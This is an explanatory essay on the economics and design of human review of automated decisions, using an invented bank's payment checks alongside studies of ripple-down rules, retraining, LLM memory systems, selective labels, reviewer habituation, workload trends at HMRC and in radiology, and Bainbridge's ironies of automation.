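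Testing and monitoring can show that a system goes wrong in one case in 500, but a reviewer can call the customer to find out whether a particular payment is wrong. Even the bank's reluctant reviewers stop 144 of the 180 faulty payments they see, all of which would go out without review. At \$200 each, the stopped payments save \$28,800 a day, against \$17,400 for reviews and \$400 for wrongful stops.

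Green's objection is stronger where nobody can check the reviewers in this way. A bank usually learns eventually whether a payment was fraudulent, but an official who decides whether a family deserves support may never find out whether the decision was right. Policymakers can then assume for years, without any evidence, that the official is catching errors.

Reviewers probably need time and authority to decide cases accurately, but having both doesn't guarantee accuracy. Defenders of human review fairly attribute many of its failures to how organisations set it up. The job-centre advisers in Poland, for example, were overloaded, so their record is weak evidence of what people with time and authority could do. But radiologists have both, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers in everyday work.

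Giving reviewers more time is also expensive. If the bank allowed nine minutes per case instead of six, it would need 18 more reviewers and spend another \$8,700 a day. If each faulty payment costs the bank \$200, reviewers would have to stop 44 more a day to cover that expense, but they currently let through only 36. If each costs \$5,000, they would have to stop only two more a day.

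## Using resolved cases to reduce later referrals

The invented bank spends about \$17,400 a day reviewing 2,176 payments, and many of them raise a question that a reviewer answered last week. Resolving a case can prevent similar referrals later, but only if the reviewer records more than the decision and somebody then changes the input form, the rules, the model or the limits.

### Four ways to prevent the next referral

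The bank can correct the cause of an error before a payment reaches its checks. Suppose a reviewer repairs an address that a customer typed as free text, and records which field was wrong, what it should have contained, and which app or client sent the payment. Each month an analyst counts these notes by source. If most of the bad addresses come from one screen, a developer replaces its single address box with separate boxes for street, town and country. Laboratories have done something similar with orders for blood tests. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* lists one large laboratory where errors in test requests fell by 73%, though the figure comes from the company that sold the laboratory its software.

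If the data are right but the system handles them badly, the bank can add a rule. The reviewer records the fact that settled the case, an analyst checks whether the software can read that fact, and if so, the bank makes it a condition in the rule. This wouldn't work for the payment to the builder, because the reviewer released it after learning that the builder had given the customer his account number in person, and no field of the payment contains that. The bank could start asking customers about it in the app, but a fraudster can coach them to give the right answer.

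To retrain the model, the bank adds reviewed payments to the training data, fits the model again, and compares the old and new versions on payments that were not used to train either. The input data for each payment must contain only the information available when the system scored it. The reviewer must record what she found out about the payment as well as what she did with it. If she returned a payment because the customer never answered the phone, the bank shouldn't label it as fraudulent in the training data.

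Finally, the bank can let the system decide more cases. The bank looks for a group of referrals where the software's proposed decision nearly always matches the reviewer's, such as transfers between £10,000 and £20,000 to payees the customer has paid before, and raises the limit for that group. To do this, it needs a record of the software's proposal, the reviewer's decision, and whether she used any information the software lacked. She should decide before she sees the proposal, because otherwise a high rate of agreement may only mean that she copied it.

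### What to record besides "approved"

An approval with no reason may be enough for retraining, but it doesn't record the cause or the deciding fact. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) propose a fuller record, based on appeals by sellers whom Amazon had blocked. A first reviewer rejects an appeal and a second checks the rejection. The record has four parts: the evidence, the reviewer's check of it, what the result implied, and the decision. For example, a reviewer compares an invoice with a register of suppliers, concludes that the supplier relationship is real, and reinstates the seller.

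Ordinary records leave out what the reviewer checked. Du and colleagues found that second reviewers often overturned a rejection because they had looked up something the first reviewer had not, rather than because they reasoned better. A model given only the file and the final decision can't learn that the outcome depended on this check, and may generate a plausible but unfounded reason instead.

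The record also needs to include which cases the answer covers. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) draws lessons from finished tasks using prompts that require each lesson to include when it applies and when it does not. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a company chatbot that can't answer whether parental leave covers adoption. Someone in human resources answers by email, and three weeks later another employee asks the same question. The paper proposes that the chatbot offer the human resources expert a short list of answers and store her choice as policy. One option is to decide adoption requests case by case, which would stop the chatbot from turning one answer into a general rule.

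Some systems can't learn from referrals because they keep no record of them. The compliance tool in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) gives each referred case a score, a summary and a priority, then prints them without storing anything.

Reviewers can record some feedback later, but not all of it. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Airbnb support staff to record which of two suggested replies was better, whether they used it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what information was missing. Leaving the first three until after the conversation made little difference to quality. But notes on missing information agreed with the checkers' view 76.5% of the time when staff wrote them immediately, and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards.

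### The return on one fix

Suppose that 150 of the bank's daily referrals have the same cause, each takes six minutes, and a fix would prevent 80% of them. It saves

$$150 \times 0.8 \times 6 \text{ minutes} = 720 \text{ minutes} = 12 \text{ hours a day},$$

which is the work of two reviewers. At \$8 a review, that is \$960 a day. If the fix costs \$24,000 to build and \$160 a day to maintain, it pays for itself in

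$$\frac{24{,}000}{960 - 160} = 30 \text{ working days}.$$

Fixing a cause that produces only five referrals a day would save \$32, which doesn't cover the same maintenance. The bank should therefore count referrals by cause before it fixes anything, and look for cheaper fixes for the rare causes.

Fewer referrals save the bank money only if it employs fewer people or gives them other work. Until then, customers wait less because utilisation of the 30 reviewers on duty falls from 91% to 86%.

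The calculation also assumes that the 120 payments no longer need review. Correcting an address upstream usually removes that need. A rule that releases the payments without review saves the same 12 hours, but it also releases any faulty payments. Under the second version of the cost rule, the bank gains only if fewer than about 5% of the payments are faulty when each faulty payment costs \$200, or fewer than about 0.2% when each costs \$5,000.

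### How ripple-down rules work

*Ripple-down rules* let experts correct a rule-based system themselves, one case at a time. Researchers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney developed the method after GARVAN-ES1, their program for interpreting thyroid tests, became hard to maintain. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains that builders of earlier expert systems gave little thought to maintenance because they expected to work out a complete model in advance.

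Each rule has a condition, a conclusion, and the case that led an expert to write it. It can also have exceptions, which are rules of the same form. If a rule's condition holds, the software provisionally accepts the rule's conclusion and then tries its exceptions. If the condition doesn't hold, the software tries the next rule at the same level. The final conclusion comes from the last rule whose condition held.

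When an expert disagrees with a conclusion, the correction goes like this:

1. The expert enters the right conclusion.
2. The software finds the rule behind the wrong one and shows its stored case beside the new case, with the differences between them.
3. The expert picks one or more differences that justify the new conclusion.
4. The software turns these into the condition of a new rule, attaches it where the new case's path through the rules ended, and stores the new case with it.

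At the invented bank, three such rules might look like this:

| Rule | Condition | Conclusion | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The amount is over five times the customer's usual payment | Refer | £9,000 to a stranger's new account |
| Exception to rule 1 | The payee is the tax authority | Release | £9,000 for the customer's own tax bill |
| Exception to that exception | The tax reference belongs to somebody else | Refer | £7,000 towards a fraudster's tax bill |

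The reviewer who wrote the middle rule compared the £9,000 tax payment with the £9,000 fraud. The amounts were equal, so she used the payee to tell them apart. Some months later, a fraudster persuaded a customer to pay the fraudster's own tax bill. A reviewer compared that payment with the genuine one and used the reference number instead.

The expert only has to say why the new payment differs from the old one, not describe how she judges payments in general, which most people find difficult. The new condition is false for the old payment, so that payment keeps its conclusion. The new rule can affect only payments that reach the same place in the tree.

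This protects only one old case. If the reviewer had picked "the payment has a reference number" as the difference, the rule would have correctly released the tax payment but also released many frauds. The bank should still test a new rule on all the earlier payments that would reach it. Experts may also have to write the same exception in several places. Later versions of the method reduce the repetition by letting a case have several independent conclusions.

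When researchers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 this way, they replaced about 650 complex rules with about 550 simpler ones and went from writing about two rules a day to ten an hour.

### PEIRS and later laboratory systems

The first large system built in this way was PEIRS, which wrote comments on blood test results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a trainee pathologist added about 2,000 rules, only about 200 of them before the system went into use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day. A pathologist checked every comment, so the system reduced the writing pathologists had to do but not the reading. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS.

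Some of its creators founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. The company's customers have built more than 800 sets of rules, the largest with about 16,000, and produce over 28 million patient reports a year. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. The pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. That is at most about 100 hours in total, or two minutes per rule, which fits the company's figure of a minute or two. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which analyses the company's logs, found that experts could add rules very quickly however large or old the set was.

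Human checking has also become less common. At St Vincent's a pathologist read every comment, but more than 80% of patient-specific reports across the company's customers now go out without a person validating them. Laboratories can choose which reports need validation, so they have both added rules and let the system send more reports unchecked. These figures come from the company, which is partly owned by Paul Compton, one of the method's developers, who has a small share. They cover rules, hours and reports, but not the share of comments that pathologists corrected each year or the number of wrong comments that went out unread. Fewer hours spent on rules might therefore mean either fewer errors or less checking.

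Rules written by experts can also work better than statistical models on unfamiliar cases. IBM researchers compared several ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses. All did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole country, presumably because the people who wrote the rules knew what an address should look like.

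### Retraining and active learning

A bank with thousands of reviewed payments may prefer to retrain its model, especially when the useful signal is a weak combination of many fields that no reviewer could describe. Collecting and checking labels usually takes longer than the computing. The fraud system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) refits its decision stage on new labels in minutes on a single machine. At Airbnb, an update took three months when staff labelled old conversations in spreadsheets, but only weeks once support staff labelled cases as they worked.

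The effect on quality was smaller. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of the top eight retrieved documents that were relevant. It rose from 35.7% to 39.4% after training on the old kind of labels and to 41.0% with the new kind. Training on a mixture of old and new labels worked better than training on new ones alone, even for recent cases.

In some products, a correction doesn't reach the model until someone has checked it. UiPath's *Human-in-the-loop validation* describes software that sorts incoming messages and refers those it can't classify confidently to an employee. After the employee makes a correction, the software tags the message as an exception and lets it proceed. A trainer later labels the message properly, and only that label may enter the training data. This check keeps out incomplete answers, since an employee in a hurry may correct only the label needed for the current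 task. However, employees keep receiving the same kind of message until the trainer has labelled it.

*Active learning* means choosing the cases whose answers would teach the model most. Reviewing another obviously sound salary payment teaches it almost nothing, while reviewing one it can't classify may change many later scores. The simplest method is to send reviewers the cases where the model is least sure. Another is to keep every candidate model still consistent with the data and send reviewers the cases on which those models disagree. DeSalvo and colleagues use a version of this to decide which experts' answers to pay for. If two remaining candidates differ by 0.6 in their loss on a case, on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm requests an answer with a probability of at least 60%.

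The gain over picking cases at random can be modest. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, tested a system called ARIA on 11,846 cases from the payment service TikTok Pay. In each, the software had to decide whether a new user was the same person as somebody on a watchlist. Only 156 were. Each method could put a limited number of questions to the company's compliance experts:

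| Method | True matches found, 100 questions | True matches found, 1,000 questions | Others cleared, 100 questions | Others cleared, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 79.5% | 85.9% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Questions where the model is unsure | 80.1% | 87.2% | 72.2% | 78.5% |
| ARIA | 83.3% | 89.1% | 74.2% | 80.3% |

Without any questions, the same language model found 70.5% of the matches and cleared 65.4% of the others. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking any questions at all, and less came from choosing them well.

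### Language models that reuse past resolutions

ARIA stores what the experts tell it and looks this up for later cases, without retraining its language model. Each stored item has a date and a status: valid, possibly outdated, or superseded. When an expert's answer contradicts an older item, ARIA changes the older item's status or asks the expert which is right. To choose items for a new case, it multiplies scores for validity, recency and relevance, so a superseded item gets zero however relevant it is.

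The system performed better when experts explained their answers. When they answered 100 questions with only "match" or "no match", it found 79.5% of the matches instead of 83.3%, and cleared 71.4% of the non-matches instead of 74.2%.

With no limit on questions, ARIA asked 3,121, or about one for every four cases. The average handling time fell from 12 minutes with human experts to 0.41 minutes. But the system missed about 9 of the 156 matches and wrongly matched almost 1,400 other people. A match typically stops someone from opening an account, so a company that relied on ARIA alone would save nearly all the work but turn away one honest applicant in eight. He and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance in the main tests, so their results don't show whether the system needed less help over time.

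ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, uses a related system for its cloud customers. The system, described in *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026), stays in the conversation after a human analyst has taken over. If it can't answer a question and the analyst can, it stores the question with her answer. If it answers, it later compares its reply with what she went on to say. It keeps the stored item if the two agree, adds missing context if they differ slightly, and deletes the item if the reply was plainly wrong. In one incident in June 2025, it learned a temporary workaround from an analyst and gave it to another customer with the same fault later that day.

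In a test on 300 conversations, the model that ByteDance uses got 15% of its answers right without the stored knowledge, 41% with it, and 59% when the system also reviewed its own answers. An analyst was in the conversation to correct the other 41%. If nobody mentions the topic again, the software counts its answer as correct, even though the customer may have given up. The software gave at least one answer in 40.5% of conversations during one month, but Liu and colleagues do not report how much time analysts spent before and after its introduction.

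Giving a language model old cases can make its decisions worse. In Du and colleagues' test on seller appeals, a model given only the new appeal agreed with the second reviewer 70.8% of the time. Adding similar past appeals as plain text lowered agreement to 63.0%, probably because details that mattered in one case distracted the model in another. Agreement reached 95.8% when the past cases were in the four-part form and the model could ask for more information. The test set had only about 25 appeals, so a single appeal changes these figures by about four percentage points.

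They then ran the system alongside the human reviewers on 136 live appeals, and its decisions matched theirs in 132. It never approved a seller whom the reviewers kept blocked, but with only 47 approvals, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6%. The reviewers still decided every case, so their workload did not change.

Language models can also turn corrections into ordinary rules. *RuleChef* (2026) presents a tool that does this, so people can read and edit the rules, and the finished system runs without a language model. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the approach at the Chinese courier company SF Express for decisions about who is liable for damaged parcels. They sorted errors by whether a rule was missing, wrong or in conflict with another rule. They then grouped the errors by cause and wrote one correction per cause, which in one round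 meant two corrections for six errors.

Some causes were undocumented habits. The company's software showed a parcel's current liability code rather than its original one, so rules that relied on the code failed whenever a reviewer had already changed it. Accuracy in one round dropped from 90% to 70% before the team noticed.

The finished rules agreed with the auditors in 79.6% of cases, against 72.7% for the language model they replaced. Approving every case would have scored 74.6%, so the rules improved on that by only 5 percentage points. On cases from outside the training set, the rules scored 77.3% and automatic approval 76.6%. People still reviewed every case, so the referral rate stayed at 100% here too.

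A university study, *What Students Actually Ask* (2026), gives a figure closer to a reduction in work. Reusing 114 stored entries covered 871 of 4,093 student queries (21.3%), an average of 7.6 queries per entry. Reuse alone does not prove success, though. The software agent in *How²* (2025), which asks a teacher model how to carry out tasks, could take more than two-thirds of the answers from storage when it had a memory, but this did not necessarily make it succeed more often.

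### Selective labels

All these methods learn from the cases people have seen. Suppose an insurer's software handles 5,000 windscreen claims and 5,000 water damage claims. It refers 500 windscreen claims, which happen to be typical of the rest, and reviewers find that it would have decided 10 of them wrongly. It is confident about water damage and refers none of those claims, but it decides 8% of them wrongly:

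| Claim type | Claims | Referred | Errors that reviewers see | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Water damage | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 500 |

The insurer would conclude from its records that the software errs in 2% of claims, when the true rate is 5%. Retraining on the 500 reviewed claims makes the software better at windscreen claims, so the recorded error rate falls further, but the 400 errors remain. If the insurer then lets the software decide more claims on its own because the recorded rate is low, it will see even fewer of the software's mistakes.

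A random check of 100 water damage claims would almost certainly reveal the problem, since it would find eight errors on average and none only about once in 4,000 times. But pooling the results would give 18 errors in 600 claims, or 3%, which is too low. The insurer has to weight each reviewed claim by one divided by its chance of selection. A windscreen claim, with a one in 10 chance, counts as 10 claims, and a water damage claim, with a one in 50 chance, counts as 50. This gives the correct total of $10 \times 10 + 8 \times 50 = 500$ errors. DeSalvo and colleagues weight their experts' answers in the same way to keep the training data from misrepresenting the whole. The correction works only if every claim has some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for types of claim that reviewers never see.

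Refusals hide errors in another way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes feedback on how every option would have turned out from feedback on only the chosen option. A bank that pays a fraudster usually hears about it eventually. If it permanently stops a payment, it may never learn that the payment was sound, and the model will keep treating similar payments as faulty.

### Delayed labels and reviewers' errors

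The bank also learns some of the correct answers late. Suppose customers report half of all missed frauds within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. At its middle threshold, the bank misses 20 fraudulent payments a day, or 600 over 30 days, but by the end of those 30 days it knows of only about 167 (28%). If it then trained a model on those payments, the other 433 would be wrongly labelled as sound.

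The bank could train only on payments at least 90 days old, by which time it knows of 87.5% of the frauds, but the training data would then contain no examples of a fraud method that appeared last month. It could instead keep recent frauds that customers have already reported and leave out recent payments whose outcome is uncertain. Frauds would then be too common in the data, so the bank would have to correct the model's scores.

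Delayed complaints also make new rules look better than they are. If the bank stops reviewing a group of payments on 1 March and counts complaints on 31 March, it sees little more than a quarter of the damage. It should compare the old and new arrangements over the same length of time after payment, for instance by counting the complaints made within 30 days of each payment.

Reviewers' decisions include mistakes. If the bank trains its model on the decisions of the reluctant team from the earlier example, 36 of the 180 faulty payments will be labelled sound, and 20 of the 164 payments labelled faulty will be sound. Scattered mistakes do limited harm, because a model averages over many cases. But if most of the 36 belong to one type of fraud that reviewers don't recognise, the model learns to give that type low scores. The bank then stops referring those payments, and reviewers lose the chance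 to notice the mistake.

Reviewers' standards can also slip as they get used to a system. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 14.5 percentage points more of it in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The code changes had not become smaller, and approval of code written by humans fell over the same period. The agents might have improved, but the rise in approval tracked each reviewer's experience much more closely than the date. A company that trained its agents on these approvals would teach them to meet increasingly lenient standards.

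At SF Express, auditors saw the software's answer before giving theirs. Zha and colleagues warn that this may have made the auditors more likely to agree with it, which would make the software look more accurate by an unknown amount. They suggest having auditors decide some cases without seeing the answer. A bank could do this for a small sample of cases and also send some of them to a second reviewer.

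Filtering the labels also helps. Airbnb used a language model to remove doubtful labels, including those that conflicted with what the employee had told the customer. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for one part of the system and 34.5% for another. The system retrieved 70.8% of the relevant documents with the filter and 67.0% without it, which was no better than with the old spreadsheet labels.

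### Testing a change before and after release

At SF Express, an experienced employee replaced the 62 rules with a decision tree of four without testing the change. Accuracy fell to 66.8%, below that of a language model with no rules. Zha and colleagues conclude that even experienced people can't reliably predict which changes will keep a system accurate.

The bank can start by running a new rule on past payments. This works very well for a rule that ends referrals, because the bank already has a reviewer's decision on every payment the rule would have released, though some of those decisions may be wrong. A rule that adds referrals is harder to test, because it mostly selects payments that went straight through, and the bank has information on those only from complaints and random checks.

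All versions must be tested on the same cases. The SF Express team measured two versions on different sets of parcels and at first believed that accuracy had fallen from 81.1% to 77.3%.

Next, the rule can run on live payments without affecting them. The software records what the rule would have done, and reviewers decide as usual without seeing this record. The fix from the earlier example would release 120 payments a day. After about 13 working days without a faulty one, the bank could be fairly confident that the faulty share is below 0.2%, the level at which the rule stops saving money when an error costs \$5,000. A trial like this also catches practical faults that past data can't show, such as a field that arrives too late for the rule to use.

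After the rule goes live, the bank should keep sending reviewers a random share of the payments that the rule covers. At 5%, they would spend 36 minutes a day reviewing six payments, leaving more than 11 of the 12 hours saved. With only six payments a day, reviewers would take months to detect a small rise in faults, but they would soon notice if fraudsters had started exploiting the rule.

The bank also needs to be able to reverse a rule change. The automated version of the SF Express method undoes a change that lowers accuracy by more than two percentage points. To do the same, the bank must keep the previous version ready to run and decide beforehand what result would make it switch back, since whoever wrote the new rule will probably want to give it more time. Switching back doesn't undo payments already made, so the software should record which rule released each one. If a rule turns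 out to be wrong, reviewers can then find the payments it released and try to recover the money.

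## Why the workload levels off or rises again

A bank that keeps fixing the causes of referrals soon runs out of common ones. Suppose the invented bank's 2,176 daily referrals have 1,000 different causes, and the second commonest occurs half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and so on. If the bank removes the $k$ commonest causes, the share of referrals that ends is

$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000}}.$$

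| Causes removed | Share of referrals ended | Referrals left a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1,885 |
| 10 | 39% | 1,325 |
| 100 | 69% | 668 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

The 900 rarest causes together produce fewer referrals than the ten most common, so most of them are not worth fixing. Suppose each fix costs \$24,000 to build and \$160 a day to maintain, as before, and prevents 80% of the referrals from its cause. Only fixes for the seven most common causes then pay for themselves within 250 working days, and together they reduce referrals by 28%. If better tools cut both costs by 90%, fixes for 72 causes would pay for themselves, but referrals would still fall by only 52%.

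These proportions are assumptions, and one bad input form might cause half of a real bank's referrals. But there are usually more rare causes left to find. One laboratory's set of ripple-down rules, for example, kept growing for eight years.

### Why hours fall more slowly than cases

Organisations tend to automate the simplest cases first, and those are usually the quickest to review. Suppose a team has 600 cases a day that take 3 minutes and 400 that take 20. Automating all the short ones removes 60% of the cases but only 18% of the work, and the average handling time rises from 9.8 minutes to 20. By the workload formula, the share of work saved is

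$$\text{share of cases removed} \times \frac{\text{their handling time}}{\text{average handling time}} = 60\% \times \frac{3}{9.8} = 18\%.$$

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has had a similar experience with telephone calls since it moved many simple queries online. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), a report by the auditors of British public spending, gives these figures:

| | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 (estimate) |
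|---|---|---|---|
| Calls answered by advisers | 26.3 million | 20.5 million | 16.3 million |
| Average handling time | 11 min 24 s | 13 min 48 s | 15 min 4 s |
| Total handling time | 5.0 million hours | 4.7 million hours | 4.1 million hours |

Over the first three years, answered calls fell by 22% and hours by 6%. By 2023–24, calls were down 38% and hours 18%.

The harder mix of calls is only one possible reason. Advisers may have become less efficient, or callers who finally got through may have raised several problems at once, and HMRC found it difficult to separate these effects. HMRC also answered fewer calls partly by choice. In 2023–24 about a third of calls ended after a recorded message referred people to other services, and HMRC closed one helpline for three months. Some of the work therefore moved to the callers. In 2022–23 they and their agents spent 7.0 million hours waiting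 to speak to an adviser, longer than advisers spent on the calls.

An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba isolates one of these effects, the time added by the handover itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) compares customer service chats that moved from an AI agent to an employee with similar chats that employees handled from the start. The chats took 19% longer when the query was beyond the AI's abilities, 41% longer in another type of automatic handover, and 9.5% longer when employees chose to step in. Harder queries don't explain the difference, because the chats were comparable. The employee may have to read the earlier messages and calm down a customer whom the AI has annoyed.

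If all the extra time falls on the employee, the AI has to resolve 16% of chats alone before it saves any work, or 29% with the slower type of handover. That assumes the chats it resolves would have taken as long as the others, but they were probably shorter.

In radiology, the share of cases removed from review is closer to the share of hours saved, because even difficult images take only about a minute to read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that software in the German screening programme tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the rest, so leaving the tagged examinations unread would cut reading time by about 43%.

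Chest X-rays follow the same pattern. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 images, with and without AI results. The AI saved them an average of 2.3 seconds per image when it found nothing, and no time when it found an abnormality. With AI, radiologists took an average of 10.8 seconds to read an image if the AI had found nothing and 18.6 seconds if it had found something. The study's averages imply that the AI found nothing in about 68% of the images, and that these took about 55% of the reading time.

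Automation can also create new cases. When software replaces the second of two radiologists, the two readings differ more often, and somebody has to settle each disagreement. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader*, the share of examinations with a disagreement to settle rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Workload would fall by 45% if settling a disagreement took as long as a normal reading, but only by 30% if it took four times as long. The result depends heavily on the design. Across the studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the change in the number of disagreements to settle ranged from a 29% fall to a 305% rise.

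A large saving on one task may barely change a person's total workload. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* finds that halving radiologists' reading of screening mammograms in Norway would have a low to moderate effect on their total workload, since they spend much of their time on other tasks.

### New causes, growth and drift

While the bank removes old causes of referral, new ones appear. Let $M_y$ be the number of daily referrals in year $y$, $\alpha$ the share that a year's fixes remove, $\gamma$ the yearly growth in payments, and $A$ the daily referrals that a year's new causes add. Then

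$$M_{y+1} = (1+\gamma)(1-\alpha)\,M_y + A.$$

If $(1+\gamma)(1-\alpha)$ is below one, the number of referrals settles at

$$\frac{A}{1-(1+\gamma)(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose fixes remove 20% of referrals a year and new causes add 200 a day:

| Growth in payments | Referrals a day at the start | After five years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,176 | 1,385 | 1,000 |
| 10% a year | 2,176 | 1,935 | 1,667 |
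| 25% a year | 2,176 | 3,176 | Keeps rising |

In the last row, the bank puts as much effort into fixes as in the first, and the referral rate still falls for several years. But the number of payments grows faster than the rate falls, so the bank needs more reviewers every year.

Drift can undo a year's fixes by itself. If customers start paying in ways the model hasn't seen, such as through a new instant-payment app, the model might wrongly flag 2.5% of sound payments instead of 2%. That would add 499 referrals a day, more than the 435 that a year of fixes removes. The number of faulty payments would have to rise nearly fourfold to add as many referrals.

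The bank would notice a sudden jump of that size, because the daily total normally varies by only about 90 either way. If the same increase came gradually over a year, each week would look much like the last. The bank should therefore also compare the number of referrals for each reason with a fixed starting point.

New rules and rising prices also add work. The government barely raised most income tax bands while earnings grew, so HMRC had more taxpayers to deal with. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, the number of people paying income tax rose by 10%, and the number paying the higher rate rose by 38%. HMRC estimates that this increased calls and letters by 1.1% in 2023–24. HMRC also has to deal with firms that claim refunds for many taxpayers, and these firms may account for up to a tenth of its letters.

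When the limit for human review is a fixed sum of money, inflation takes more payments over it each year, as it does with incomes and frozen tax bands, even if nobody decides to refer more cases. If the number of payments above any amount is inversely proportional to that amount, 3% annual inflation increases the number above a £10,000 limit by 34% in ten years.

Poor service creates work as well. HMRC attributes 72% of its calls in 2023–24, up from 65% in 2018–19, to its own errors and delays, customers' mistakes, and people chasing progress. People chasing progress made at least 13% of all calls. A backlog therefore leads to more calls, and answering them takes staff away from clearing it.

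The number of calls can also rise again after a successful change. HMRC let people claim and manage child benefit online in 2023. According to figures in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, the number of calls HMRC answered about the benefit fell from 1.38 million in 2022–23 to 1.02 million the next year, then rose to 1.14 million. Answered calls depend on staffing as well as demand, so HMRC may have answered more calls without receiving more.

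### Opponents who adapt to thresholds

Fraudsters, unlike most customers, try to avoid review. Suppose the bank refers all payments above £10,000, which produces 300 referrals a day, 30 of them fraudulent. The fraudsters work out the limit and start asking victims for £9,500. The bank still spends 27 staff hours a day reviewing the 270 legitimate payments, and finds no fraud.

If the bank lowers the limit to £9,000, it catches the frauds again and refers 300 sound payments, on the same assumption about amounts as before. If the fraudsters then move to £5,500 and the bank lowers the limit to £5,000, it refers 540 sound payments, so the work nearly doubles even though the number of frauds has not changed. The bank could make it riskier for fraudsters to stay below the limit by keeping the limit secret and referring a random share of the payments just under it.

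A score based on many measures is harder to avoid than a single limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. The Singaporean bank OCBC, where they work, uses it to look for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The old system used fixed rules, such as a limit on the number of payments to new recipients within a set period of days. Zhang and colleagues say that mules can defeat such rules by slightly changing their tactics, and that somebody has to keep readjusting the rules by hand.

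The new system scores each customer on 280 measures, and a language model then writes the analysts a short explanation of each alert. The first two rows below come from the paper and the rest follow from them:

| | Fixed rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Mules confirmed | about 129 | about 269 |
| Alerts that were not confirmed | about 82 | about 33 |
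| Alerts reviewed for each mule found | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Analysts reviewed almost a third fewer alerts for each mule they found, but they had 43% more alerts to review. The extra work was probably worthwhile because they found twice as many mules, though it would have disappointed a manager who had bought the system to shrink the team.

The number of alerts depends largely on how many the analysts can handle. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold that fits this capacity, and in tests on past cases about one known mule in five scored below it. They say the bank could raise more alerts with little loss of accuracy if it had more analysts. A better detector gives the bank a reason to keep its analysts as long as there are more mules worth finding.

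The system had been live for only one month, with three analysts, so it is too early to know how mules will respond. The figures for the old rules are an average over five reports. The paper gives a figure of 100 reviewed cases a week in December 2025, or about 400 in four weeks, which doesn't match 302 a month. Analysts said the written explanations made alerts easier to assess, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure handling time.

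### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Her examples came mostly from industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it goes wrong. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. People can end up with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks that the designers have given little thought to supporting.

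At the same time, the operators get less practice. Physical skills decline without use, so someone who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner. People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they gain it mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the operators of her day were relying on skills from running plants by hand, which the next generation would never learn. Operators also need time to understand what a plant is doing. Those who ran one manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to do this, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency cannot.

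The harder mix raises reviewers' error rate even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose the team with 600 short and 400 long cases gets 1% of the short ones wrong and 10% of the long ones. Its error rate is 4.6%, and it rises to 10% once software handles the short cases. A manager might blame the reviewers for the increase. The bank should also stop using the old averages in its cost rule, because the review cost and error rate for the remaining cases are about twice those averages.

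The argument about practice is less clear for a review team, because the team can shrink. Suppose the bank removes the 100 most common causes of referral and cuts its reviewers in proportion, from 36 to 11. If a problem comes up about once every two days, each reviewer used to see it about once every 62 working days and now sees it about every 19, so reviewers get more practice with rare problems. But they lose the ordinary cases, from which new reviewers learn what a sound payment looks like.

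Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. A bank could get a similar effect from its random checks, which consist almost entirely of ordinary payments. Bainbridge opposed making the automatic system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted test cases avoid this problem if reviewers learn afterwards which cases were tests.

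Bainbridge's evidence on fading skill concerns people who control physical processes, and a payment reviewer's skills may last longer. A bank could test this by planting a few cases of a type it has automated and comparing reviewers' results from before the automation with their results a year later. The test is worth doing if the bank relies on reviewers to take over when the software fails. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

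### Amazon's checkout-free shops and Waymo's remote assistants

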